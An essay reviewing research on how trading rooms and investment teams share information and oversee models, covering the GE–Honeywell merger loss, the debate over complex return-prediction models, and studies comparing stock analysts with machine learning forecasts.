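The bank's managers had thought about where information would travel. *Tools of the trade* (Beunza and Stark, 2004) describes the same room, which held 160 people and ten trading desks, each with its own way of valuing securities. The merger desk valued a target company by the price of its buyer. The convertible bond desk treated a company's shares almost as if they were bonds, and the statistical arbitrage traders bet that prices would return to their recent average. The room's manager, called Bob in the study, wanted these groups to overhear one another. He didn't let traders stack their screens so high that they couldn't see across the room, and he moved each person about every six months, because people who had sat together kept talking after they were separated.

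One trade shows how the seating could help traders. In January 2001 Investors Group offered to buy MacKenzie Financial and let shareholders choose between cash and Investors Group shares. The cash was worth more, but MacKenzie's directors could not take it without seeming disloyal. A desk that specialized in unusual situations sat between the merger desk and the desk that lent and borrowed shares. It worked out that it could borrow shares from holders like these, take the cash option itself and later return shares to them.

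The plan would lose money if few other investors chose cash, so the traders listed the twenty largest shareholders and guessed what each would do. The hedge funds' choices were hard to guess, so the head of the desk shouted across to ask the merger traders, who were working on the same deal, what they were choosing. They shouted back that they were taking cash. He assumed other hedge funds would do the same, and he was right.

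People also helped run the bank's automated trading programs, which the traders called robots. One robot could not distinguish a broken data feed from a calm market, so its screen had a meter that stopped moving when prices stopped arriving. Such a fault could lose a bank money. One day, share prices were delayed at some other banks, and their traders bought securities that looked cheap only because the prices were old. International Securities made $2 million in an hour by selling to them. Tom, who ran the robot, also listened to the neighbouring desks, and if he heard enough screams, he considered switching it off even when every dial was green.

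The bank mixed people who used different methods but separated those who used the same one. It kept its four statistical arbitrage traders apart so that their robots would not become alike and lose money on the same day. The FundaPod design similarly keeps its agents from reading each other's work.

Beunza and Stark say that the trading room earned considerably more than the industry average, and they attribute this to the exchange between desks. They had no second room for comparison. Good traders, or a manager good at hiring them, might have earned as much with high screens and fixed seats.

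Some of the thinking behind a fund's decisions can also happen outside its office. Iain Hardie and Donald MacKenzie studied a small hedge fund in 2007 and described it as an economic actor made up of its partners, their equipment and outside firms such as its brokers. A fund can be small because other firms do so much of its work. This matters more now that firms buy so many of their AI systems from suppliers, because an analyst may be able to trace a number only as far as the supplier.

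### When prices reassure everyone

Max's worry about the Whitman spread was part of a regular practice. Traders turn a price into an estimate of what their rivals believe, and then compare that estimate with their own. Beunza and Stark call this reflexive modelling. Suppose a target's shares will be worth V if the merger succeeds and D if it fails, and that they now trade at P. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the probability of success that the price implies is

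p = (P − D) / (V − D).

With V = $50, D = $40 and P = $48, the implied probability is 80%. A desk that believes the true figure is 95% values the shares at $49.50 and sees a profit of $1.50 per share. But the difference also gives the desk a reason to ask what its rivals know. The implied probability is the output of a model, so it depends on the formula used. A simpler formula that Beunza and Stark list for merger desks leaves out the fallback price D and gives 96% for the same $48 share price.

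The comparison is useful when it makes traders doubt themselves. In March 2003, while HSBC was buying the American lender Household International, the spread jumped on news that Household was shredding documents. A trader who had no plans to look into document shredding would have seen the jump and asked why. Traders can use prices to benefit from research that rivals would never show them, which is why Beunza and Stark describe the market itself as a means of distributed cognition.

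The practice fails when rivals have missed the same thing. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that a deal has an obstacle he has overlooked. If his rivals search independently, the spread might be narrow 90% of the time when no such obstacle exists and only 30% of the time when one does. A narrow spread should then lower his estimate from 10% to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.81), or 3.6%. But if his rivals' databases all have the same gap as his, the spread will be narrow 90% of the time in either case, and his estimate should stay at 10%. If he and his rivals lower their estimates anyway, they will bet too much, and their purchases will narrow the spread further. Beunza and Stark call this resonance.

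Resonance differs from the informational cascades that FundaPod is designed to prevent. In resonance, everyone does the research and keeps to an independent model, but then gains unwarranted confidence when others agree.

One case is General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell. European regulators had never blocked a merger that the American authorities had approved, and merger traders gave little weight to the possibility. On February 27, 2001, the number of press articles that mentioned Honeywell together with Mario Monti, the European competition commissioner, rose sharply, but the spread between Honeywell's share price and the value of General Electric's offer barely moved. On June 12, the European Commission came out firmly against the merger, and Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10%. Professional merger traders, who had held 53% of Honeywell's shares, lost about $2.8 billion, the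 largest loss of its kind between 1985 and 2004.

International Securities lost $6 million. The trading room's manager told Beunza and Stark that "everyone's database lacked a field" for a European refusal. Because all the existing fields looked fine, he had encouraged Max to raise the position from four million to six million.

Beunza and Stark attribute the desk's loss to that increase, but the manager's figures suggest a smaller effect. If the loss grew in proportion to the position, the desk would have lost about $4 million anyway because it had misjudged the regulator, and resonance would explain the other $2 million. The study shows that traders shared a blind spot and that one desk grew more confident because of it, but it has no record of how much other funds across the industry added to their positions after looking at the spread. It is plausible that the feedback greatly enlarged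 the $2.8 billion loss, but the evidence is weak. Beunza and Stark were not in the room at the time and reconstructed the events from interviews and prices. Max accepted their explanation when they put it to him, which is weaker support than if he had offered it himself.

Atticus Global, a New York hedge fund that looked for mergers in which other traders were most confident, didn't have the same blind spot. It bet against this merger and made 10%. The mechanism doesn't depend on the technology of 2001. Funds that rely on the same language model or the same supplier's data could all be missing the same field without knowing it, and might then crowd into the same trades.

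### Is a learned model still a tool?

Hutchins describes the speed card booklet as a memory that nothing the crew does can alter, which makes it dependable. A learned model, however, can be retrained, and the staff's decisions can affect what it learns. Suppose loan officers approve applicants with a predicted default rate of 20% only when an interview has convinced them. Fewer than 20% of those borrowers will probably default. If the bank retrains the model on its past loans and keeps no record of the interviews, the new model will rate similar applicants as safer, including those the officers would have rejected after an interview.

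A learned model can also be opaque, which causes a problem for the method. Hutchins prefers to study the cockpit rather than the mind partly because an observer can see the cards, markers and dials, but nobody can read a large neural network in that way.

Hutchins answers both points in his own writing. He argues that the term "cognitive artifact" refers less to a class of objects than to processes in which people combine their skills with some structure outside themselves. By that standard, the theory covers a learned model whenever people fit their work around it, whether or not the model changes. The systems he studied also changed, since sailors learned and left, and traders at International Securities refitted their robots to new markets. Hutchins could also explain a good deal about a cockpit without saying what happened inside the pilots' heads, and a researcher can study an opaque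 model the same way, by following what goes in and what comes out. Kristian Bondo Hansen has since applied the theory to machine learning in trading.

This reply saves the method by grouping the model with the pilots, but a crew knows things about a pilot that an investment team does not know about a model. Pilots share a standard training, so each has a fair idea of the mistakes the other might make. A plotter understands a bad bearing because he used to take bearings. Reviewers share no such background with a learned model, so they must test it to find out where it tends to go wrong.

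### Does the theory predict anything?

After a disaster, it is easy to map how information moved and mark where it was lost, as with the field missing from the GE–Honeywell databases. The theory would be more useful if it could predict which handover will fail, or how often. Hutchins sets a more modest aim in the cockpit study, writing that one of a theory's main purposes is to help people look in the right places for answers.

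Hollan and colleagues propose a cycle in which observation suggests experiments, experiments inform the design of new tools, and the tools change the workplace under observation. For example, some navigators say they feel a bearing of 135 degrees as a direction relative to their own bodies. An experiment could test whether this helps them catch errors, which observation alone can't establish. Kirsh, in *Distributed cognition*, suggests turning the theory's principles into metrics for comparing designs. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins offers principles that he says separate successful cockpit designs from unsuccessful ones.

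These claims are testable, though they concern displays and controls. Hollan and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that nobody had yet carried out the whole cycle on a single problem. The finance studies used only observation and interviews.

An experimenter could test resonance by giving traders a deal with a hidden flaw that none of their data covers, showing the market price to half of them and comparing the bets. If the theory is right, the traders who see the price will bet more, even when the experimenter tells them that everyone has the same data. Records of failed mergers are harder to interpret, because shares that trade close to the offer price have further to fall when a deal collapses. A narrow spread therefore comes before a large loss whether or not traders reassured each other.

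### Incentives and power

Hutchins studied settings such as cockpits and ship navigation, where people share a goal and gain nothing by misleading each other. His account of how they pass on information explains little about people who would rather not share it, and finance has many of them. The loan officers who kept entering new values until the system approved a loan are an example. A map of the media would show each new value, but the officers' reason for entering it lay in how the bank paid or judged them.

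A defender can answer that the theory includes organization and rank. Hollan and colleagues treat social organization as a form of cognitive architecture because it largely determines how information flows through a group. Bob's power over the seating plan fits that description, and so does Max's resistance when Bob wanted to move the merger desk next to the sales staff. Max did not want to hear them telling clients all day that mergers would happen.

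But describing the path that authority creates doesn't explain how people use authority. In the GE–Honeywell case, Max's manager urged him to take the larger position. Beunza and Stark attribute this to a price that reassured a desk of confident traders. Max may also have found it difficult to refuse his manager, but they don't explore that possibility.

Beunza and Stark consider the best-known theory based on incentives, in which people whose pay depends on how they perform relative to their rivals copy those rivals even when their own information suggests they shouldn't. They reject it for merger arbitrage because the traders they watched responded to disagreement by doing more research. That is good evidence about one morning in 2003, but it is less helpful for 2001, when traders had no disagreement to respond to and when losing money on a deal that every competitor also held might have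 done a trader's career little harm. As Beunza and Stark say, resonance can happen without bad incentives, but their evidence doesn't rule out that incentives made it worse.

### What the economists see instead

A bank can use Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's split between prediction and judgment, or Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's model of steps, to choose between arrangements by comparing their costs and payoffs. Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition doesn't provide a way to make that comparison, so a bank can't use it to decide whether a second reviewer is worth the salary.

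One weakness of the economists' models is that they treat the output of a step as the same thing wherever it goes. On a ship, an observer reports a bearing as a number, such as 135, and a plotter draws it as a pencil line on the chart. Both represent the same bearing, but a mistake is visible only in the line. A task model would also count a third bearing as wasted labour, because two are enough to fix a position, even though the third lets the crew check the other two. The saving that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen find in long chains of AI steps comes from removing handovers, where someone might have noticed an error.

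The two approaches meet in a simple calculation. Let q be the probability that a piece of work contains a serious error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and d the probability that a given check will catch it. The check is worth its cost c when

q · d · L > c.

If a piece of work has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $1 million, a reviewer who catches half of such errors is worth up to $10,000 for each piece, and one who catches one in twenty is worth up to $1,000. The inequality comes from economics. Hutchins's method helps to explain d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, which depends on what the reviewer can see and whether the information is presented in a way that exposes the mistake. Before GE's bid for Honeywell failed, another analyst with the same database would almost certainly have missed the one error that mattered, so a second opinion from that analyst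 would have been worth very little.

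## How do people who build trading models keep control of them?

People who build trading models exert most of their control before a model starts trading. They choose the data it learns from, limit how complicated it can become and decide whether it may handle money. After that, they watch the results and can switch the model off, but they seldom review individual trades. A poor early choice can therefore affect thousands of trades before anyone notices.

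### Choosing the data

Two people can build very different trading programs from the same data. *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification* (Guecioueur, 2023) studied a dozen futures trading contests on Quantiacs, an online platform where contestants write programs that trade for them. Everyone in a contest had the same prices and economic indicators, free machine learning software and a chance to win a share of the profits on up to $1 million. Contestants could not override a program once the contest began, so they could influence its trades only through its design. In most contests, a program at the 75th percentile had a Sharpe ratio at least 2 higher than one at the 25th.

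The programs were confidential, so Guecioueur looked at how much they traded on days when the platform updated an indicator. Heavy trading suggested that a program gave the indicator a lot of weight. He measured how familiar each indicator was by how often books and news articles mentioned it. He used his own machine learning model to estimate how well each indicator predicted returns. Inexperienced contestants' programs responded strongly to familiar indicators, such as exports and the unemployment rate, but weakly to those that predicted returns. Experienced contestants' programs responded to both.

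The platform had added the economic indicators between contests, nearly doubling the number of variables. Inexperienced contestants gained nothing overall from the extra data. Experienced contestants who had it beat similarly experienced contestants who didn't by more than 2 in Sharpe ratio. Few funds could expect a gain that large, and people who enter public contests may differ from a fund's staff. But the bias would be hard to catch in a fund too, because a committee reviewing a backtest sees only the variables in the model. The ones its designer left out are as easy to miss as the field missing from the merger traders' databases.

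### Limiting complexity

Many quants keep their models simple so that they can account for what the models do. Hansen (2020), in *The virtue of simplicity*, reports that quants who use machine learning are fond of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not add anything unnecessary. They don't expect to explain every detail of a model, but they want a "feel" for it, meaning that they understand its basic logic and can interpret its output.

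Suppose a model forecasts a stock's return next month as a small fraction of its return over the past year. A quant can say in advance that this model will keep buying last year's winners and will lose money when they fall. Nobody could make such a prediction by reading the weights of a large neural network. Drawing on distributed cognition, Hansen describes how machine learning lets a trading team find opportunities it would otherwise miss, but leaves the team to make sense of a part of its own system that is unavoidably complex. A simple model gives the quant a fair idea of the mistakes to expect, as taking bearings did for the ship's plotter.

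Quants also keep models simple to avoid overfitting. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from the finance industry, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk. Twelve of the 45 mentioned the danger of overfitting, and some of them used Ockham's razor to guard against it. A simple model is easier to understand whether or not it forecasts well, but the belief that it forecasts better is an empirical claim that could be false.

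Firms also differ in how far they trust their models. In *Model Talk* (2020), Hansen describes three "calculative cultures", or sets of habits for using data and models. In the first, people trust models completely. In the second, they doubt a model's accuracy and treat it as a rough aid. In the third, they are sceptical while developing a model but trust it once it is in use. Hansen argues that complex machine learning models displace human judgment in these cultures.

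Man Numeric, where people review signals but not trades, resembles the third culture. This approach depends on how well people do that early review and how well the firm monitors for changes in the market. Hansen's interviews show how quants think about this risk, but not which culture makes more money.

### From an alert to a telephone call

People can safely use a model they don't fully understand if they have another way to check its output. Hansen and Borch describe a case at the clearing division of a large European bank. A clearing bank settles trades between buyers and sellers, and this one also lent clients money against collateral to fund their positions. Every day its risk team estimated how much each client's portfolio could lose by the next day. The team's standard statistical models assumed normal markets and would not detect a fault in a client's trading program.

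The head of the team saw that the bank had begun to store large amounts of transaction data, and hired a machine learning specialist to make use of it. They built a neural network that learns without labelled examples. Nobody tells it which past trades were faulty. It looks for trades that differ greatly from the rest. A case would run like this:

1. A client that normally makes one trade a second sends 10,000 in one second.
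2. The network flags the change in the client's pattern.
3. A risk manager who deals with clients daily sees the alert and telephones.
4. The client says whether it has changed its strategy or its program has failed.

The network can't distinguish a new strategy from a fault, so someone has to ask the client. A false alarm leads only to a telephone call, which is fine if there aren't too many. The head of the team put the bank's volume at eight to ten million trades a day worldwide, so even one alert per million trades would mean eight to ten calls a day. A missed fault is worse, because without an alert no one knows to call. Hansen and Borch don't report how many faults the network caught or missed.

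At a London conference in spring 2018, Hansen heard a risk specialist from a Dutch clearing bank present an anomaly detector, possibly the same one. When someone asked why the team had run so few tests, the specialist said, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

### The model that managers refused

People who build trading models have no one to ask whether a forecast is right. A quant at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that was the best his team had ever built. It had done well in backtests covering ten years, but the team couldn't explain where its predictions came from, and senior managers refused to trade on it.

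A fund that uses an opaque model to reduce its uncertainty about the market becomes uncertain about the model instead. Hansen and Borch call this critical model uncertainty. Knowing how often the model is wrong doesn't remove it, because a manager may know that the model's forecasts are right on 53% of days and still not know which market conditions that figure depends on.

The argument builds on work by the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon. They observed that people in organizations pass on conclusions instead of the evidence behind them, so recipients have to judge a conclusion mainly by its source. A portfolio manager who doubts a conclusion can ask an analyst for the reasons behind it, but may not get any from the builders of an opaque model.

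The good backtest could also have been the luckiest of many attempts. Hansen and Borch don't say how many models the team had tried or how this one would have performed afterwards, so readers can't tell whether the managers avoided a loss or gave up a profit. Their interviews date from late 2017 to late 2020, but a committee that reviews signals from AI agents now faces the same decision.

### Explanations without causes

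A firm can also try to explain an opaque model before deciding whether to reject it. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min analyze how one trading firm tried to explain its deep neural network's predictions. They treat explanation as something experts and users have to work to achieve, and call for more research on how people do it.

For *The end of theory*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) interviewed 22 finance professionals and spent 75 hours observing industry events. Several interviewees said that explanation tools had solved their problem. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree, because the tools list the factors behind a prediction without showing what causes what. One interviewee described credit models that give "length of employment" as a reason for refusing a loan, which leaves the applicant to guess whether the lender thinks it was too short or too long.

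Better reporting would fix part of this. SHAP, a common tool, gives each input a positive or negative contribution, so a lender could say that a short time in the job lowered the score. But the lender still couldn't say why it did. If recent job changers default more often because many of them had been laid off, the model will also mark down someone who left for a better-paid job. An underwriter can see that this applicant is an exception only if they know why job changers default more often.

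Knowing what causes a pattern also helps a trader judge when it will end. Traditional financial theory supplied causes, even if simplified ones. Svetlova and Arnoldi found that some people who now build financial models don't use theory. One developer at a large investment bank, a computer scientist, said he knew none of the traditional models. At one investment bank, the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the quants.

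Other professionals correct a model's output from experience, or make up a reason for it afterwards. An interviewee said people can take "whatever economic intuition story they want" from the results. Such a story gives little control because it would have fitted the opposite result just as well. AlphaGPT has to write down its economic reason before it runs a backtest. This is a better safeguard, although a language model can probably write a plausible reason for almost any pattern.

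A third group combines machine learning with theory, for example by choosing factors from published research and using AI to group similar ones. Svetlova and Arnoldi expect models without theory to prevail because combining the two takes time and money. But their interviews also show some movement towards simplicity. One bank tried to build AI models for credit decisions but went back to rules. It now aims to use AI on the simplest cases so that people can concentrate on the harder ones.

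### The case for complexity

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) proves, under its assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. The paper argues against a long-held belief among quants, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025), that complicated models do worse because they take in more of the market's noise.

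Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, sets out their main test. Bryan Kelly teaches at Yale and works at AQR, a large quantitative fund manager, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The test runs as follows:

1. Take 15 standard predictors of the US stock market, such as interest rates and the dividend yield, with monthly data from 1926 to 2020.
2. Multiply the predictors by random weights, add them up and take the sine of the total. This gives one new feature. Repeat with fresh weights to make up to 12,000.
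3. Use the latest 12 months of data to fit a regression of the market's return on these features, with a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians call this ridge regression.
4. Forecast the next month's return and hold more of the market when the forecast is higher. Then move forward a month and start again.

With 12,000 features and 12 returns, countless sets of coefficients fit the past returns perfectly, and the method uses the set with the smallest coefficients. Adding features creates more sets that fit, so the coefficients can be smaller and the forecasts swing less. Results are worst with about one feature per observation, where only one set fits and its coefficients can be huge. Results improve with more features than that, and the most complex strategy had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4.

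Kelly argues that a small model is preferable only if it has the correct form, and that no financial model does. When a model leaves out real patterns, making it more flexible can therefore help more than the added noise hurts. He recommends including every plausibly relevant predictor, but not arbitrary ones, allowing nonlinear effects, and shrinking the coefficients.

### What the critics found inside the model

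Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the result without any learning about what predicts returns. When features greatly outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns. A month gets more weight the more its predictors resemble today's. With the settings of the original test, the similarity between two months is close to

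exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between their predictors. If last month is at distance 0.5 and an earlier month is at distance 1, their similarities are 0.61 and 0.14. (The actual weights also adjust for how much the past months resemble one another.) Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so recent months nearly always look most like the present. The strategy therefore buys after recent rises, which is called momentum. In calm periods the distances shrink and the weights grow, so it also takes larger positions when the predictors are stable.

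To test this, Nagel altered the past returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A model that learned from these returns should have given negative weights to recent returns, but the 12,000-feature model still gave them positive weights and lost money.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, show that forecasts can improve with complexity even when there is nothing to learn. Let P be the number of features, T the number of observations and σ² the variance of the noise in returns. In a simplified case with no penalty and more features than observations, a model with worthless features adds an error of

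σ² / (P/T − 1).

The added error is as large as the noise when there are two features per observation, and about a thousandth of that when there are 1,000. The model's forecasts improve because they depend less on the features and move closer to the average past return, a forecast that has none of this added error.

Guo and colleagues then reran the market test with an intercept, a constant term that lets the regression use the average return directly. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios.

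| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Forecast the average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, with the original study's preferred penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, with a penalty chosen only from earlier data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The complex model did almost exactly as well as the 12-month average, and since 1975 both have done worse than holding the market. When Guo and colleagues replaced the features with blocks from other periods chosen at random, about two thirds of these meaningless versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

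### The reply, and what remains open

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, argue that the challenges they had seen by then have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. 양 (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, a seminar presentation from Seoul National University, summarizes their exchanges with three critics. Daniel Buncic had found that simple models do better with an intercept and a different way of averaging results. Kelly and Malamud reply that they left out the intercept to stop the model from learning momentum, and that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. Álvaro Cartea and colleagues had shown that errors in the predictors can make complexity harmful, and Kelly and Malamud reply that any model fails with enough added noise.

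They answer Nagel that changing only the returns breaks the link between predictors and returns, so a model naturally fails to find it. This is a weak answer to his reversal test, because the altered returns contained a strong pattern of their own and the model traded against it. In a more important reply, they report that the model's predictive power disappears when they feed it fake predictors that move like the real ones but are unrelated to returns. Nagel removed most of the predictive content from the real predictors in a different way and found nearly the same profits as before. The random blocks that Guo and colleagues used gave a result consistent with Nagel's. Both sides can't be right about what fake predictors do in general, and the answer may depend on how each side made them.

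The critics have the better case on forecasts of the whole market from 12 months of data. They have a mechanism that explains the profits, and the advantage is missing from the last half-century. The broader claim is still open. Kelly reports similar gains in bonds, futures and foreign shares, and in a separate test on individual US stocks with 130 characteristics each. Thousands of stocks give a model far more to learn from than 12 market returns do, and Nagel says his argument only partly carries over. A failed forecast doesn't prove returns are unpredictable, since the model may have had too little data to find a real pattern. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses regressions with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable the data truly are.

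### What simplicity costs

If Kelly is right that complex models roughly double performance, a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 could reach 0.4. At 10% annual volatility, it would earn 4% a year above the risk-free rate instead of 2%. Managers who insist on the simple model would give up $20 million a year on a $1 billion fund.

Managers who understand why a model works get earlier warning of its failure. Without an explanation, they have to judge the model from its profits, which are noisy. If its true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.4, the average return takes about 25 years, or (2/0.4)², to reach two standard errors above zero. With a ratio of 2, it takes one year. Managers can therefore reasonably trade an unexplained model if its returns quickly show that it works, as they might for a model that makes many small independent bets. For a slow strategy, they need other evidence, which an explanation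 can provide. If Nagel is right, for example, anyone who trades the 12,000-feature model knows that it follows momentum and should expect losses when the market keeps reversing.

A fund can also limit how much it relies on a model it can't explain. Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reported that machine learning produced about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund. Cliff Asness, the firm's co-founder, had once doubted that the technology would make much difference there.

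The drawbacks of simplifying a model also depend on what the quant simplifies. Guo and colleagues point out that counting parameters can be misleading. A model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty effectively predicts a single average, while one with 15 features and no penalty has 16 free parameters that can fit noise. A quant worried about overfitting can therefore keep many variables and shrink their effects. Dropping variables makes a model easier to explain but risks losing information permanently.

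A simple model can hide the bias that Guecioueur found, because the finished program looks the same whether its designer left a variable out for simplicity or because it was unfamiliar. He shows that a designer who fears the worst from unfamiliar variables ends up with the same model as the Lasso, a standard method that penalizes coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Guecioueur estimates that contestants used 25 to 50 more variables after one contest's experience, so many of the earlier omissions probably had little to do with a preference for simplicity. A fund could check for this bias by having someone with a different background add the missing variables and test whether the forecasts improve on new data.

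## Do analysts and models forecast better together?

An analyst and a learned model can forecast better together than either can alone, even if one is clearly worse. This works only if they make different mistakes and their forecasts are weighted sensibly. In the strongest evidence, which covers stock analysts from 2001 to 2018, a program weighted the forecasts. People who weight the forecasts themselves can end up less accurate than the model alone.

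### Why a worse forecaster can still help

Suppose an analyst and a model each forecast how much a retailer's shares will return over the next year, and that neither is too high or too low on average. Let h be the typical size (standard deviation) of the analyst's error, m the typical size of the model's, and c the correlation between the two. A combined forecast gives the analyst a weight w and the model the rest. The weight with the smallest expected squared error is

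w = (m² − c·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2c·h·m).

If the analyst is typically off by 12 percentage points and the model by 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the analyst's forecast should get a weight of 40/124, or 0.32. The combined forecast is then typically off by 9.3 points, less than either alone. The table shows how much these results depend on the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the analyst | Error at the best weight | Error of a plain average |
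|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

The analyst's best weight is zero when c = m/h, here 0.83, so the analyst's forecast adds nothing. When c is higher, the best weight is negative. At c = 0.9, an analyst's forecast of 20% and a model's of 10% combine to about 7%, because the analyst tends to make the same errors as the model, but larger. Few funds would use a negative weight, since a small error in estimating c could change its sign. A plain average needs no estimate of c, but here it does worse than the model alone once c passes 0.65.

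The formula assumes unbiased forecasts. If the analyst is usually 8 points too optimistic, a weight of 0.32 on the analyst's forecast adds about 2.6 points of that bias to the combined forecast. A fund with good records can subtract the analyst's usual bias before combining the forecasts.

### Stock analysts against a model, 2001 to 2018

Analysts at brokerages publish target prices, which are forecasts of what a share will cost in 12 months. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared these forecasts with those of a machine learning model. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* gives the published figures. The study's sample had 1,153,565 target prices for 6,315 companies, from 11,890 analysts at 861 brokerages.

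For each target price, the model made its own forecast from information available just before the analyst issued theirs. It used company accounts, industry and economic data, past returns, and text from filings, news and social media, but not analysts' forecasts. In a 2022 draft of the study, Cao and colleagues describe the model as a blend of five learning methods, from penalized regressions to a neural network. They judged the forecast with the smaller squared error to be more accurate.

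The model won 54.5% of the time. It did best against weak analysts. The 7.3% of analysts who had performed well in each of the past five years were about even with it, winning 49.3% of their comparisons.

Cao and colleagues also used machine learning to predict and remove the analysts' biases. This raised the share of analyst forecasts that beat the model from 45.5% to 46.5%, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). Correctable bias therefore explains only about one of the 4.5 percentage points by which the analysts fell short of 50%.

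The model's 54.5% win rate against analysts is less informative than it looks. In the draft, the researchers say they kept improving the model until they were confident it would beat analysts as a whole, so its overall win was partly a design goal. A win rate also ignores the size of each win or loss. A model that wins 54 comparisons narrowly and loses 46 badly can have a larger average error than the analysts. And some analysts may set target prices to please clients or the companies they cover, in which case the comparison partly reflects their motives.

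The team's stated aim was to beat analysts overall, so the differences between companies are more informative than the overall result. Analysts did better on companies that were small and rarely traded, had many intangible assets (such as research or a strong team), were in fast-changing industries, or were in financial distress. The model did better when there was a lot of clear public information. Banking researchers would expect roughly this division between soft and hard information. But the model predates today's language models. Text contributed only 9.3% of its predictive power, and a current system might extract much more from the same filings.

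### Adding the analyst to the model

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined model beat the original model in 54.8% of comparisons, and it improved more for the kinds of companies where analysts had done well on their own. In the draft, analysts working alone did worse when there was more public information to process, but their forecasts remained just as useful to the combined model.

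The combination also reduced extreme errors, which the draft defines as errors larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. Analysts made such errors in 9.3% of forecasts and the model in 7.8%. The combination avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the model's. The 40% better measures what analysts add, because the model alone would have avoided any extreme error that only the analyst made. For a fund that has the model, adding analysts would cut the rate from 7.8% to about 4.7%, plus any new extreme errors that the combination creates, which the draft describes as minimal.

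In this arrangement, the model makes the final forecast and the analyst's view is one input. The analysts never saw the model's forecast and did not know that a model would later use theirs. The study therefore supports collecting analysts' independent forecasts and letting a model weigh them. It doesn't show that analysts would do as well if they made their forecasts after seeing the model's. Analysts who know about the model might also adjust their forecasts to influence the result, as some loan officers did with their bank's approval system.

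Cao and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to people using AI themselves. Vendors began to sell "alternative data", such as satellite images of shops' car parks, for different companies at different times. The study compared analysts' accuracy with the model's before and after the data became available for a company, using unaffected companies as a control. Analysts who covered the affected companies caught up with the model, and the gains were concentrated at brokerages that had been hiring people with AI skills.

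That pattern suggests that analysts benefited from machine-processed data, but the researchers inferred its use from analysts' employers and the companies they covered. Brokerages that hire AI specialists may also have bigger research budgets. In a preliminary draft, Ye finds a similar pattern in a wider setting, with human analysts gaining more than algorithms as information about companies improves.

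### Automated analysts and the incentive to say "buy"

A few firms were already selling automated stock recommendations in the 2000s. Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human Versus Machine*, call these products robo-analysts and describe them as computer programs that human analysts assist. According to AIwire (2020), an earlier draft of the paper studied 75,000 reports from seven firms since 2004.

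The robo-analysts spread their recommendations more evenly across buy, hold and sell than human analysts did. They were less likely to recommend fashionable stocks or companies that might soon pay for investment banking services. They also revised their reports more often. In the 2020 draft, their buy recommendations looked better than human analysts', but their sell recommendations were less effective.

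The results don't separate the effect of the program from the effect of the firm that owns it. A brokerage that hopes to manage a company's next share issue has a reason not to rate that company's shares a "sell", whether a person or a program writes the report. The same software at such a brokerage might learn to give more favorable ratings, or a manager might override it. A human analyst at a firm with no banking business might give ratings as balanced as a robo-analyst's. These systems also date from well before ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a language model would be in the same job.

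### Earnings forecasts

Even in Cao and colleagues' own data, analysts forecast company earnings more accurately than the model, winning 69.2% of comparisons on 5.9 million quarterly forecasts. A version of the model that included the analysts' forecasts beat 55% of those forecasts.

Part of the analysts' advantage may come from the companies they cover. Managers have some discretion over reported earnings, such as when to record a cost, and may use it to reach the figure analysts expect. The forecast then helps to bring about the result. Cao and colleagues preferred to study share prices because a company has much less control over its share price in a year's time.

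Analysts' earnings forecasts are also too high on average, and more so for years further ahead. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) measured this optimism as the gap between analysts' forecasts and those of a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model used company accounts, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts. The analysts' forecasts were among the most important inputs, so analysts knew something that was not in the accounts. Companies with the most over-optimistic forecasts were also more likely to issue new shares, which suggests that their managers recognized the optimism and issued shares to take advantage of it.

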